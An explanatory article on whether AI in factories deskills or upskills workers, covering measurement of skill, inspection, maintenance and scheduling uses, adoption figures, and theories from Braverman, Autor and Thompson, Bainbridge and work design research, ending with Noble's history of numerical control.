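# Deskilling and Upskilling of Factory Workers under AI-Assisted Production

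## What deskilling and upskilling mean in a factory that uses AI

Deskilling is a fall in the knowledge, judgment and practice that a job requires, and upskilling is a rise. People have argued over both since the first mechanised factories, and Harry Braverman's 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* shaped much of the modern debate. Factories now use machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote) to inspect parts, predict breakdowns, adjust machines, guide assembly and assign work. The question is whether these uses make shop-floor jobs require less skill or more, and how they affect workers' freedom, effort and pay.

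Studies of whether AI deskills or upskills factory workers often contradict one another. This is partly because plants differ. It is also partly because researchers measure different things, so two of them could visit the same plant and correctly report opposite results.

A hypothetical plant that makes metal castings employs 20 inspectors, who need three months to learn their job, and 5 maintenance technicians, who need three years. Management installs cameras that spot defects. A year later the plant has 8 inspectors and 7 technicians, and a new inspector, who now only re-checks the castings that the cameras pick out, is competent after one month. A researcher who looks at the inspector's job will report deskilling, because the training time has dropped by two thirds. A researcher who looks at the whole workforce will report upskilling, because the average training time per employee has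 risen from 9.6 months to 17.3. But that average rose only because the plant cut inspectors and hired technicians, and no job became more demanding. A psychologist might instead switch the cameras off and ask the remaining inspectors to find defects unaided, to test whether they have become worse at it.

Deskilling and upskilling are changes in skill content, which is what a job requires regardless of who holds it. Skill decay is a person's loss of ability through lack of practice. Workforce composition is the mix of occupations and qualifications in a plant, which can change while every job stays the same. Training alone is little evidence of a change in any of these. If a plant sends all its operators on a data course and then has them press the same buttons, their jobs still require the same skills as before.

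### How researchers measure skill and job quality

Researchers cannot observe a job's skill content directly, so they use proxies. Training time, which is how long a newcomer takes to reach normal performance, is probably the closest to the definition. But a worker can learn the routine of a job quickly and still need years to learn what to do when something breaks. This matters a good deal when software handles the routine, because a manager's estimate of training time then depends on whether they have ordinary days or breakdowns in mind.

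Task ratings are scores that analysts or jobholders give an occupation for things like problem-solving or precision. They allow comparisons across thousands of occupations, but each score applies to the whole occupation. A quality inspector gets the same score in a plant with cameras as in one without them, so a study that relies on these ratings can detect changes in workforce composition but will miss most changes within a job.

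Qualifications describe the worker rather than the job, and employers sometimes ask for a diploma simply because many applicants have one. Wages are easy to find in official records, but they also depend on labour shortages, union strength and the firm's profits, so a pay rise is weak evidence of upskilling. The remaining measure is self-report, through questionnaires or interviews such as those in the OECD's case studies of firms that had adopted AI. Workers know things about their jobs that no database holds, but their answers also reflect what colleagues think and whether they welcomed the change. Measuring skill decay requires testing the person without the aid, ideally alongside a similar person who never had it.

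AI can change workers' autonomy as well as their skills. Autonomy is a worker's say over the order, method and pace of the work and over the decisions made in it. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, and the classic one is the Job Diagnostic Survey, which the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham developed in 1975. An observer in the plant can also check for concrete signs of autonomy, such as whether an operator can override a machine setting and whether anyone objects. A job's autonomy and skill requirements do not always change together. For example, a technician may need more knowledge than before to interpret a sensor alert but lose the choice of which machine to look at next.

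Work intensity is the effort a job demands per hour, through speed, workload or mental strain. Output per hour is a poor measure of it, because a better machine can raise output without any extra effort from the worker. Cycle times, the length of breaks and workers' own reports of strain are better measures. Job quality is the broadest of these terms and covers job content, autonomy, effort, safety, pay and security. No single number can measure it, and a new system can improve safety while reducing autonomy.

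### Five uses of AI on the shop floor

*AI in manufacturing*, an OECD chapter on EU industry, lists eleven areas of application for AI, including energy forecasting and product design. The uses that most directly change a shop-floor worker's day fall into five groups.

The most familiar example is visual inspection. A camera photographs each weld seam, casting or circuit board, and a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, scores how likely the picture is to show a defect. Engineers train the network on a large set of photographs that people have labelled good or bad. Before such systems, an inspector examined the parts by eye and knew which scratches a customer would tolerate. With the system in place, the inspector looks mainly at parts it has flagged, rules on the doubtful ones and sometimes labels new images for retraining. Engineers also set the cut-off score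 for flagging a part. A low cut-off leaves the inspector clearing good parts all shift, while a high one lets defective parts through. The OECD chapter names changing light, subtle defects and high rates of false results as common difficulties, and these are where an inspector's judgment remains useful.

Predictive maintenance uses sensors that record vibration, temperature or electric current. Some models learn a machine's normal pattern and raise an alert when the readings depart from it. Others estimate how long a component will last. Maintenance crews used to service machines at fixed intervals and check for trouble by sound and touch on their rounds. With the new system, the technician receives an alert, works out whether it is real and schedules the repair before the part fails. Serious breakdowns are rare, so the model has few examples to learn from.

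In automated control, a system measures a process and adjusts it without waiting for a person. Ordinary controllers have done this for decades, but they hold a machine at settings that somebody chose. A learned controller also picks the settings, such as the pressure in an injection-moulding machine or the temperature of a weld. One way to build it is reinforcement learning, where software tries out adjustments and keeps those that reduce scrap, usually in a simulation because failed trials on real equipment are expensive. The operator once read the gauges, looked at the rejects and turned the dials, drawing on experience of how a given batch of material behaves. Under automated control, the operator watches, handles start-ups and steps in when an alarm sounds. Many plants instead use decision support, where the software recommends a setting and the operator accepts or refuses it. Even if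 the model is the same, the operator's job is different because they still have to know when a recommendation is wrong.

Assistance systems guide a worker through a task step by step, using a screen, a projector above the bench or smart glasses. In assembly, a light may mark the bin that holds the next part while a camera checks that the previous one is in place. Assemblers used to learn the sequence from a colleague or a paper sheet and had to remember how product variants differed. With the system, a newcomer can build an unfamiliar variant on the first day, and a veteran's memory of the variants matters less. Language-model assistants are newer. A worker types or speaks a question about a fault code, the software searches manuals and old repair logs for relevant passages, and the model drafts an answer. Previously, the worker would have checked the manual or, more likely, phoned the longest-serving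 colleague.

Scheduling software decides which job goes to which machine and when, usually to finish the whole batch as early as possible. A planner or supervisor used to do this with a spreadsheet or a whiteboard, and workers could often argue for a different order. Now the next job appears on a terminal. This is the mildest form of algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, pace, monitor or evaluate work. Stronger forms can easily follow, because a system that assigns jobs also records when each one started and ended, and a manager can use those records to compare workers.

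The introduction to Lee, Su and colleagues' *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* describes inspection, maintenance and scheduling as tasks that once relied heavily on manual intervention and that algorithms can now handle. This is accurate about what the technology can do but slightly oversimplifies how plants work. The same introduction lists noisy and incomplete data, models that perform poorly when engineers move them to another machine or factory, and difficulty fitting models into existing production. Someone in the plant has to notice and deal with each of these problems. Whether an operator or an engineer does this work is a choice about job design, and that choice strongly affects whose job comes to require more skill.

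### AI, robots and Industry 4.0

Much of the evidence cited about AI and factory skills is really about industrial robots. Robots are machines that move, and most have historically repeated a fixed program without learning. AI in a plant is often software attached to a camera or a sensor. The two overlap when a robot arm uses a vision model to work out where to grip a loose part. Plants also tend to adopt them together. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that US plants that used industrial AI went on to invest more in industrial robots. But the technologies have separate histories. In 2021, sixty years after the first industrial robot went to work, 12% of US manufacturing plants used robots, and 31% of those in transport equipment did, according to Census figures cited by Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank.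 A robot that takes over welding removes a physical task, while a model that recommends weld settings changes a judgment, so there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on skill.

Official statistics do not clearly separate AI from other automation. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts autonomous robots and self-driving vehicles as AI. An earlier US survey included automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that carry materials around a plant, among its five AI-related technologies, according to the review of past studies in *From the firm- to the application-level* (Hoffreumon and colleagues, 2026).

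Industry 4.0 is a broader term still, covering the linking of machines, sensors and software across a plant. Lee and colleagues trace it to the networked sensors, cloud computing and virtual models of equipment that spread in the 2000s and 2010s, and they date the rise of AI as a central theme in manufacturing to 2014 onward. An Industry 4.0 plant can therefore have tablets at every station and live dashboards without using any machine learning. When a survey finds that jobs changed after a firm invested in Industry 4.0, the cause may have been the AI, the tablets, or a reorganisation that came with them.

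### How many factories use AI

Official figures on AI use depend heavily on whether statisticians ask about production or the whole firm. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and until autumn 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it widened the question to any business function. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that the rate in manufacturing then jumped by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies a rise from about 4.7% to about 12.2%. A little of that is probably growth in the weeks between the surveys, but most of it is presumably office uses such as writing marketing copy or sorting invoices.

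In February 2026, 13.9% of US manufacturers used AI for any function, according to an analysis of Census data by the software vendor Digit Software, summarised in *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026). The quadrupling in the title is unreliable because it compares answers to an old survey question with answers to a new one. The share of manufacturers using AI is probably higher now, since the rate among all US businesses rose from about 18% in February to 25% in the survey period that ended on 1 November 2026, as the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows. But the survey's wording changed again during that time. Since 19 October, following an executive order, the Census Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", and its examples now include computer vision for quality control (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).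 That example may prompt some factories to count inspection cameras they had not thought of as AI.

AI is still uncommon in production. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed a more detailed Census supplement covering all sectors in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. They report that 52% of the businesses with AI used it for sales and marketing, while AI was least common in production, distribution and sourcing.

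European figures are similar. In 2024, 10.6% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used AI, up from about 7% in 2021, according to Eurostat data in the OECD chapter. Only 2.8% used it to optimise production processes, a category that covers predictive maintenance, quality control and autonomous robots. That share was higher in pharmaceuticals (7.6%) and petroleum (10.7%). More manufacturers (4.6%) used AI to analyse text. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) cites Eurostat data showing that AI use across all sectors rose from 13.5% of enterprises in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Analysing written language was again the most common use in 2025, at 11.8% of enterprises, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

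None of these measures isolates the shop floor. An engineer who designs a part with AI may count as using it in production, and a language-model assistant on a mechanic's phone may not count at all. The results depend just as much on who is surveyed. When McElheran and colleagues analysed a mandatory Census survey of about 28,500 US manufacturing plants, 22.8% reported some AI use as of 2021, far above the rate that manufacturing firms reported four years later. That survey was purpose-built and counted plants, while the biweekly survey counts firms, 57% of which have fewer than five employees across the US economy, by Allen's figures. Once McElheran and colleagues weighted the answers by how intensively plants used AI, the rate was much lower. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a US trade group, cites a 2025 survey by its own digital arm in which 51% of manufacturers used AI.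 NAM included this figure in a submission to the White House on industrial policy, but it is not comparable with the official rates.

For a study of jobs, the share of workers matters more than the share of firms. Businesses with at least 250 employees are under 1% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and large manufacturers report AI use at more than twice the rate of small ones. Individual use is higher still. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 47.7% of people employed in US manufacturing used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026. That figure includes accountants and sales staff as well as machine operators, so it doesn't measure use on the shop floor alone.

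## Theories of how automation changes skill and control

Adoption figures don't show what happens to jobs in the plants that install AI. Most theories about this are older than industrial machine learning, and they cover different parts of the problem. Marxist writers ask why managers would want jobs to need less skill. Economists ask how pay and employment change when a machine takes over part of a job. Some psychologists study the operator who monitors the machine, and work design researchers study how managers and engineers divide up the remaining work.

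### Braverman on planning, cost and control

Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) started from a contradiction in what people were writing about work. They said that modern jobs needed ever more education, but also that workers were increasingly unhappy with tasks that needed hardly any. Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith and worked in steel fabrication before becoming a publisher, thought the unhappiness was the better guide to what was happening to most jobs.

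His main premise, taken from Karl Marx, is that an employer who hires someone for a day buys labour power, the capacity to work for that time, rather than a fixed amount of work. How much work the employer gets depends on what happens during the day. If only the workers know how long a job takes and how best to do it, they also control the pace, and a manager who suspects them of going slowly can't prove it. Marxists connect this struggle over effort with exploitation.

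In Braverman's account, managers solve the problem with the methods that the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor called scientific management. They first collect the knowledge that workers have built up in their trade, often by timing their work with a stopwatch. They then move planning into a separate office, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. This lets them prescribe every step of the work, because nobody on the shop floor knows enough to dispute it. Taylor wanted each worker to receive written instructions a day ahead, including the exact time allowed for the task.

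Managers can also save money by splitting up skilled jobs. Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832 that an employer who has one person do a whole job must pay for the skill needed for the hardest part, even while that person does the easy parts. If the employer splits the job, only a few people need that skill. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when nearly every machine had an operator "of smaller calibre and attainments", who would therefore be cheaper to employ.

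Braverman's clearest factory example is Ford. All-round mechanics assembled the early cars. In January 1914 the company started its first moving line for final assembly, and within three months assembling a Model T took a tenth of the time it had before. Managers could now set the pace of work by changing the speed of the line. The company had also replaced its graded bonuses with a flat rate of $2.34 a day, since the new jobs left little room for one worker to be better than another.

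AI inspection cameras fit this account well. When inspectors label photographs to train the camera's model, engineers gain control of part of the inspectors' judgment, and the plant can then hire people who have never learned to judge a casting. The theory predicts that managers will tend to use AI in this way, making shop-floor jobs quicker to learn and easier to pace. It does not predict that the average level of training in a plant will fall, because Braverman expected planning and engineering departments to grow as they took over thinking once done on the shop floor.

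Critics often accuse Braverman of idealising craft work. He anticipated the charge and replied that he had always been a modernizer, that science-based production was necessary, and that he felt "nostalgia for an age that has not yet come into being". This answers the charge of sentimentality well, but the size of any fall in skill still depends on the starting point. A conveyor job requires much less skill than a coppersmith's trade, but perhaps no less than the job of the labourer who carried the coppersmith's materials. Anyone who applies the theory to AI therefore has to say which earlier job they are using for comparison.

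A more damaging objection is that managers need cooperation as well as obedience. Burawoy (1982), in *Manufacturing Consent*, drew on ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory to ask why workers work as hard as they do. According to Carter's summary in *Defending Marx and Braverman*, Burawoy answered that firms have to win workers' consent and obscure how much the firm gains from their work. Taylor's methods set managers and workers against each other, which made consent harder to get and limits how far managers can separate planning from doing. The economist Andrew Friedman had made a related point in the 1970s with the idea of "responsible autonomy", in which managers can give workers discretion and status so that they use their initiative for the firm. Paul Thompson, who led the later debate on the labour process, concluded that managers may deskill workers at one time and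 widen their discretion at another.

The point about cooperation probably applies even more to AI. Inspectors who expect a camera to replace them have little reason to label its training images carefully, and operators who notice that a model has begun to fail may not report it.

Workers can also resist openly or leave. Ford's labour turnover reached 380% in 1913, and late that year the company had to hire 963 people for every 100 it wanted to add. This turnover and a union drive pushed Ford into announcing the five-dollar day in 1914. Critics such as the sociologist Tony Elger complained that Braverman's theory had no place for such struggles. Braverman had deliberately left out workers' consciousness because he wanted to describe the changes in work before asking how workers responded.

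Carter, whose essay is openly partisan, adds that Braverman expected managers to achieve full control only within limits and unevenly across industries. He also cites Peter Armstrong, an earlier defender, who argued that deskilling was a tendency rather than a universal law. This seems a fair reading of the book, but it makes the theory harder to test. If workers' resistance or a shortage of labour can block the tendency, then finding demanding jobs at one plant does not count against the theory, though finding simplified jobs there would still support it weakly.

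### The task model

Economists usually explain changes in skill without reference to a struggle over control. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced the task model in 2003, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have since extended it. The model treats a job as a collection of tasks, and firms give each task to a machine or a worker, depending on which does it more cheaply. Computers take over routine tasks, meaning those whose steps a programmer can write down, and complement the people who do the rest. Measuring the diameter of a shaft is routine, but working out why the diameters have begun to drift is not.

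Automation displaces workers from some tasks, which reduces their share of what the firm produces. It also raises productivity, so the smaller share comes out of a larger total. Firms may also create new tasks in which people have the advantage. In the simplest model, average pay equals workers' share of the tasks multiplied by output per worker. Suppose a production line involves ten equally important tasks and workers do eight. If machines take over two more, the workers' share falls from 80% to 60%, and pay rises only if output per worker grows by more than a third. If the plant also creates new tasks for workers, their share recovers and pay can rise with a smaller gain in output per worker.

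In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) trace new kinds of work to surges in demand at particular times and places, so new tasks do not appear automatically whenever old ones vanish. They also find that new work creates areas of expertise that earn a premium. On a shop floor, checking and retraining a vision model might be such work, but the task model does not specify whether an operator or an engineer would get it.

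The model predicts that factory workers will lose the tasks that machines do cheaply and spend their time on the others. Machine learning changes which tasks machines can do cheaply because it does not need written rules. Whether a task is routine is therefore a less reliable guide to whether AI will take it over than it was for earlier computers.

The main objection to the model is that wages in routine-heavy occupations have not consistently fallen, although these occupations have shrunk in industrialised countries over the last four decades, as the model predicts. Productivity gains or new tasks may have kept wages up, but a model that allows wages to rise or fall is hard to disprove unless researchers measure the lost tasks, the new tasks and the gain in output separately. The model also treats occupations that lose similar amounts of routine work as similarly affected, which is a serious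 weakness.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effects of automation depend on which tasks a machine removes as well as how many. They add two assumptions to the task model. The first is that expertise is hierarchical, so a worker with expertise *e* can do a task of difficulty *t* only if *e* ≥ *t*. The second is that tasks are bundled into jobs, so everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. A person who can't do the hardest remaining task therefore can't enter the job.

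A hypothetical inspector divides the day equally among three tasks: loading parts, which takes one week to learn; measuring them, which takes four; and judging borderline defects, which takes forty. The average learning time is 15 weeks. The plant can automate either judging or the other two tasks.

| | Before automation | Machine loads and measures | AI judges defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work left for the inspector | All three tasks | Judging | Loading and measuring |
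| Average learning time | 15 weeks | 40 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Hardest remaining task | 40 weeks | 40 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Predicted pay, relative to other jobs | – | Rises | Falls |
| Predicted entry to the job | – | Narrows or stays the same | Widens |

When the machine loads and measures parts, inspectors spend all their time on the work that few people can do, so they become more productive and their pay rises. When AI judges the defects, almost anyone can qualify as an inspector within about a month. New people enter, employment tends to grow, and pay falls even though each inspector may process more parts. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) make the same comparison for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Output per worker rises in both cases, but the direction of pay and employment depends on whether the lost tasks were expert or inexpert.

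The prediction that fewer people will qualify for the job is less secure than the others. In the formal model, who can enter depends on the hardest remaining task. In the example, that task is judging, both before and after the plant automates loading and measuring, so the same people qualify even though the average learning time rises from 15 weeks to 40. Autor and Thompson use the average in their statistical tests and expect fewer people to qualify when it rises. This could happen in a real plant because newcomers can no longer earn a wage by loading and measuring while they learn to judge. The plant would then have to pay for 40 weeks of training in advance or look for experienced inspectors. But this explanation relaxes the assumption that everyone in the job does every task.

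To test the theory, they compared official US job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks 303 occupations had lost and gained. They rated a task as expert if its description used field-specific words that are rare in ordinary English. In occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, wages fell and employment rose relative to other occupations. The reverse happened in occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones.

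Two clerical jobs lost routine work to computers, with opposite effects on employment and pay. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Computers had taken over basic bookkeeping and left the problems that needed specialised knowledge. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Computers had taken over much of their expert work and left counting, stocking and weighing. This explains why wages did not fall consistently across routine-heavy jobs. As the older task model predicts, employment also grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them.

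The data end in 2018, so they mostly concern ordinary computing. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI and expect it to raise the barriers to some occupations while opening others to more people. The same inspection camera could have either effect. If it clears the obviously good parts and sends the doubtful ones to a person, that person's average case becomes harder. If it also sorts the doubtful parts, the person may be left only with loading parts into the machine.

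Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because clerks became so productive that firms needed fewer of them, whether or not qualified people were scarce. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output grows strongly when its price falls. That assumption is doubtful for inspectors, because a plant needs only so many inspections for a given number of castings. Vacancies would help distinguish the two explanations, since a plant will struggle to fill its posts if qualified people are scarce, whereas experienced inspectors will be looking for work if it simply needs fewer of them.

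The assumption that jobs stay bundled is also questionable. Babbage advised employers to break such bundles up. A manager could hire one expert to judge defects for the whole plant and lower-paid workers to load, and average expertise would then be a poor guide to either job. Autor and Thompson reply that splitting tasks has drawbacks, because people have to communicate and often have to be in the same place. But they do not model how firms decide what to bundle, which is the subject of Braverman's theory.

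### Bainbridge on lost practice

The economic models described so far focus on what a job requires and assume that the worker remains able to do it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, questioned this assumption for industries such as chemicals and power, where operators control a continuous process. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Ironically, a more advanced system can make the operator's contribution more crucial while giving the operator less chance to prepare for it.

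Taking over from an automatic system requires physical and mental skills, and both fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while inexperienced ones overcorrect and make the process swing around the target. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may have lost this skill. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall without use. People learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Even a well-practised operator needs time to understand the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time, and the automatic system has probably failed because something unusual is happening.

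Watching the system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance showed that even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty arises when a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then has the operator check those decisions.

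Bainbridge's theory therefore predicts that the job will involve less day to day and the worker's ability will decline, while rare emergencies will require as much knowledge as before or more. A single measure of skill would not capture this mixture. The theory also predicts that the problem will appear late, because the first people to supervise an automatic system have usually run the process by hand and can rely on that experience for years. Their successors never acquire it. A researcher who visits a plant a year after it installs automated control may find that everything works well and miss the problem.

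Her remedies include letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or using simulators where that is impossible. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses.

Bainbridge's argument is strongest for furnaces, chemical reactors and other processes that are dangerous or expensive to interrupt. It applies less where an operator can just switch off a malfunctioning assembly cell, as is often possible in an ordinary factory, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and inexpensive. Frequent faults also keep people in practice, so inspectors may retain their skills better with an unreliable new vision model than with a mature one. Bainbridge argued that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get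 the least practice, so by her reasoning the problem would remain even if AI almost never failed.

### How much practice a firm should preserve

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that employs a worker who is less productive than its AI. The firm decides how much work to give the worker anyway, for practice. Giving the worker more lowers output while the AI is functioning, but the AI sometimes fails, and output then depends entirely on the worker's skill.

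Skill in the model grows when the worker takes part and fades when the AI does everything. Let *π* be the probability that the AI fails, *γ* the rate at which unused skill fades and *φ* the rate of learning. The share of work that the firm must route through the worker to keep skill constant is then

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

The required share rises as failures become rarer. With the researchers' illustrative values (*γ* = 0.3 and *φ* = 0.5), it is about 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time, and would be about 92% at a failure rate of 5%. This expresses Bainbridge's irony mathematically, because workers need skill to handle failures but also practise that skill by handling them.

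The firm's incentives worsen the loss of skill. If workers cannot move to another employer, the firm values their skill only as insurance against AI failure, so it preserves less skill when it expects the AI to be more reliable. A more capable AI that fails just as often does not change this decision. The firm also gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise least as they improve.

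Worker mobility can reverse this last result. When firms pay similar wages, they can compete for staff by offering jobs that build skill, which matters most to workers who are already skilled. Practice may then go mainly to the most skilled workers among those still below the AI's standard. But if workers respond only weakly to such offers, mobility reduces investment in skill, because the firm pays for practice that later benefits a rival.

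In other recent models, skill decay can result from a calculated decision. Singh and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Caosun and Aral in which a decision-maker who looks ahead may still adopt enough AI to erode skill in the long run, an outcome they call the "augmentation trap". In a 2025 model by Bastani and Cachon, paying people to stay vigilant becomes so expensive as AI improves that a firm may prefer a less reliable system.

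None of these models comes from factory data, and their results depend on how the researchers assume that people learn. Singh and colleagues, for instance, assume that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice, but these are the workers Bainbridge was worried about. The evidence they cite on skill decay comes from other fields. After doctors had routinely used AI during colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Something similar probably happens to inspectors who search for small defects, but to find out, a plant would have to measure how well they do with the cameras switched off.

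### Work design theory

Work design theory treats the content of a job as the result of decisions by managers and engineers, which the technology limits but does not determine. Two plants can therefore buy the same inspection camera and create different jobs with it. In one, inspectors adjust the cut-off for flagging parts, investigate why defects occur and help retrain the model. In the other, engineers do this work remotely and inspectors lift flagged parts off the belt.

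In *The redesign of blue- and white-collar work triggered by digitalization*, Waschull, Bokhorst and colleagues (2022) divide job features into task characteristics such as autonomy and variety, knowledge characteristics such as complexity, and social characteristics such as support from colleagues. An enriched job has many of these features, while a simplified one has few. According to the related theory of sociotechnical systems, a plant works better if its designers plan the technology and the jobs together than if they choose the technology first and workers have to fit around it.

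The theory predicts that skill requirements will vary a good deal among plants with the same AI, and that jobs will be better where designers consider workers early. Waschull and colleagues followed an aerospace supplier for four years as it developed and tested shop-floor software. The software was mostly for linking machines and recording production, not AI. The company wanted to standardise how operators worked, and operators' jobs became simpler while manufacturing engineers' jobs became richer. Few of the designers' decisions followed from the software alone. The researchers found that it mattered whether users were involved early and whether the project's goals included outcomes for workers as well as for operations. Where designers knew little about work design, a good deal depended on their personal motivation.

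Braverman would have recognised this result, since planning moved from operators to engineers. Waschull and colleagues attribute it to the designers' motivation and the way the company organised the project, which it could have changed. A follower of Braverman would answer that companies keep making the same choice because it gives them cheaper labour and more control. One case can't settle this dispute. It also arose over numerically controlled machine tools, which either machinists or office staff could program.

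The software also makes some jobs easier to create than others. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, ask whether a worker has to supply the system with input, evaluate its output and edit the result, each of which can require skill. They contrast a 2023 study of customer service, where an assistant that suggested documents helped novices most, with a study of medical records, where experienced coders gained more because they could judge the suggested codes faster. Singh and colleagues report that a later version of the customer service study also found small declines in quality among the most skilled agents. Crowston and Bolici interpret the help for novices as deskilling, because a worker needs less skill to perform well. That is a reasonable inference about what the job could become, but an employer still has to decide whether to hire less skilled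 people.

The main objection to work design theory is that its recommended method is rare. Waschull and colleagues acknowledge that technology projects usually put the technical system first and adapt the jobs afterwards. If nearly all plants do this, the range of possible jobs is mostly hypothetical. Supporters can reply that the method is rare because of ignorance and bad project goals, which firms can correct. This reply would be more convincing if enriched jobs spread once managers knew about them. Supporters can also cite cases such as the paper mill that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, where automation let production workers control more of the process and take over some of their managers' functions.

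### What would count against each theory

Most of these theories can accommodate a single case that seems to contradict them, so testing them fairly usually requires comparing many plants or following workers for years.

| Theory | Prediction for AI on the shop floor | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour process theory | Managers tend to move knowledge and decisions away from operators to cut costs and gain control | Across many competing plants with weak unions and plentiful labour, managers leave settings and overrides to operators even where simpler jobs would be cheaper |
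| Task model | Workers lose the tasks that machines do more cheaply, and pay depends on output and new tasks | Workers' share of a plant's output holds steady after machines take over many of their tasks, although the plant has created no new ones |
| Expertise model | Pay falls and entry widens if AI takes the hardest tasks; pay rises if it takes the easiest | Relative pay regularly rises in jobs that have lost only their hardest tasks, with no new expert tasks to explain it |
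| Ironies of automation | Operators who only monitor lose the skills that emergencies demand | After years of monitoring, operators handle unfamiliar faults as well as similar operators who kept practising by hand |
| Skill investment models | Where workers rarely change employer, firms cut practice as AI becomes more reliable, and give the most to the least skilled | Such firms increase practice as failures become rarer, or reserve it for their best workers |
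| Work design theory | The same system leads to different jobs, depending on how managers and engineers design them | Plants with the same system end up with nearly identical jobs, however early they involve workers and whatever goals they set |

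## What studies of earlier computer-controlled machinery found

Computers have guided factory machines since the 1950s, so researchers have had decades to compare predictions about skill with what happened. The machines they studied did not use machine learning. Most either followed instructions a person had written or showed measurements to a worker, who decided what to do.

### Numerical control and record-playback

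A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, shapes a part by cutting metal away. Machinists traditionally guided the tool with cranks and levers while they watched, listened and felt for trouble. Under numerical control, a program guides the tool instead. A programmer turns the engineering drawing into a mathematical path for the cutting tool and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, which early machines read from tape. Later computer numerical control (CNC) machines have their own computers, so an operator can in principle change the program at the machine.

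In 1946 and 1947 General Electric, the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback, which competed with numerical control for a few years. A machinist made the first part by hand while the system recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Replaying the tape produced identical parts. The historian David Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, called this "a multiplier of skill", because the machinist still supplied the know-how for every new part.

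Noble interviewed engineers from both projects to find out why record-playback disappeared. Some of the reasons were technical. The US Air Force wanted aircraft parts too complex for record-playback to produce, and numerical control promised bigger savings on the templates and fixtures that guide a tool or hold a part. Air Force funding was another reason. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and it paid to install more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories.

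But Noble also found that managers wanted control over the pace of work, as Braverman's theory predicts. Machinists had long held back output to protect their piece rates and avoid layoffs. GE began its automation project in secret, soon after machinists led the biggest strike in the company's history. When it demonstrated record-playback to potential customers, one asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE engineer who worked on both systems told Noble that machinists controlled speeds, the number of cuts and output under record-playback, while management controlled them under numerical control.

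This is good evidence that control over machinists was a motive, but it doesn't show that this motive decided the outcome. Noble acknowledged that he emphasised it mainly because other histories had left it out. A manager with no interest in disciplining machinists might still have chosen numerical control for a wing panel. Noble's argument is stronger for simple parts, which record-playback could make just as accurately without any programmers. Two managers in Connecticut gave him technical reasons why operators could not write even simple programs, but after he had answered each one, they admitted that they did not want operators to write programs.

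### Who programmed the machines

Noble's findings from the shop floor support the deskilling thesis less than his history of the design does. He concluded that the deskilling of operators had on the whole "not taken place as expected", and he criticised Braverman for tending to infer the outcome from managers' intentions. Cutting tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone at the machine had to notice and correct for these problems. A crash was also very expensive. Many firms that first put unskilled people on the machines soon upgraded the job. Others used their most skilled machinists and paid them a premium but kept the lower official grade, so a researcher who relied on job grades would have wrongly concluded that the work had been deskilled.

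Operators also kept some control over the pace because they could turn a dial to slow the machine. Noble often found all the dials in a shop set to 70% or 80% of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%. Others locked the dials, which also stopped operators from making the corrections needed to produce good parts.

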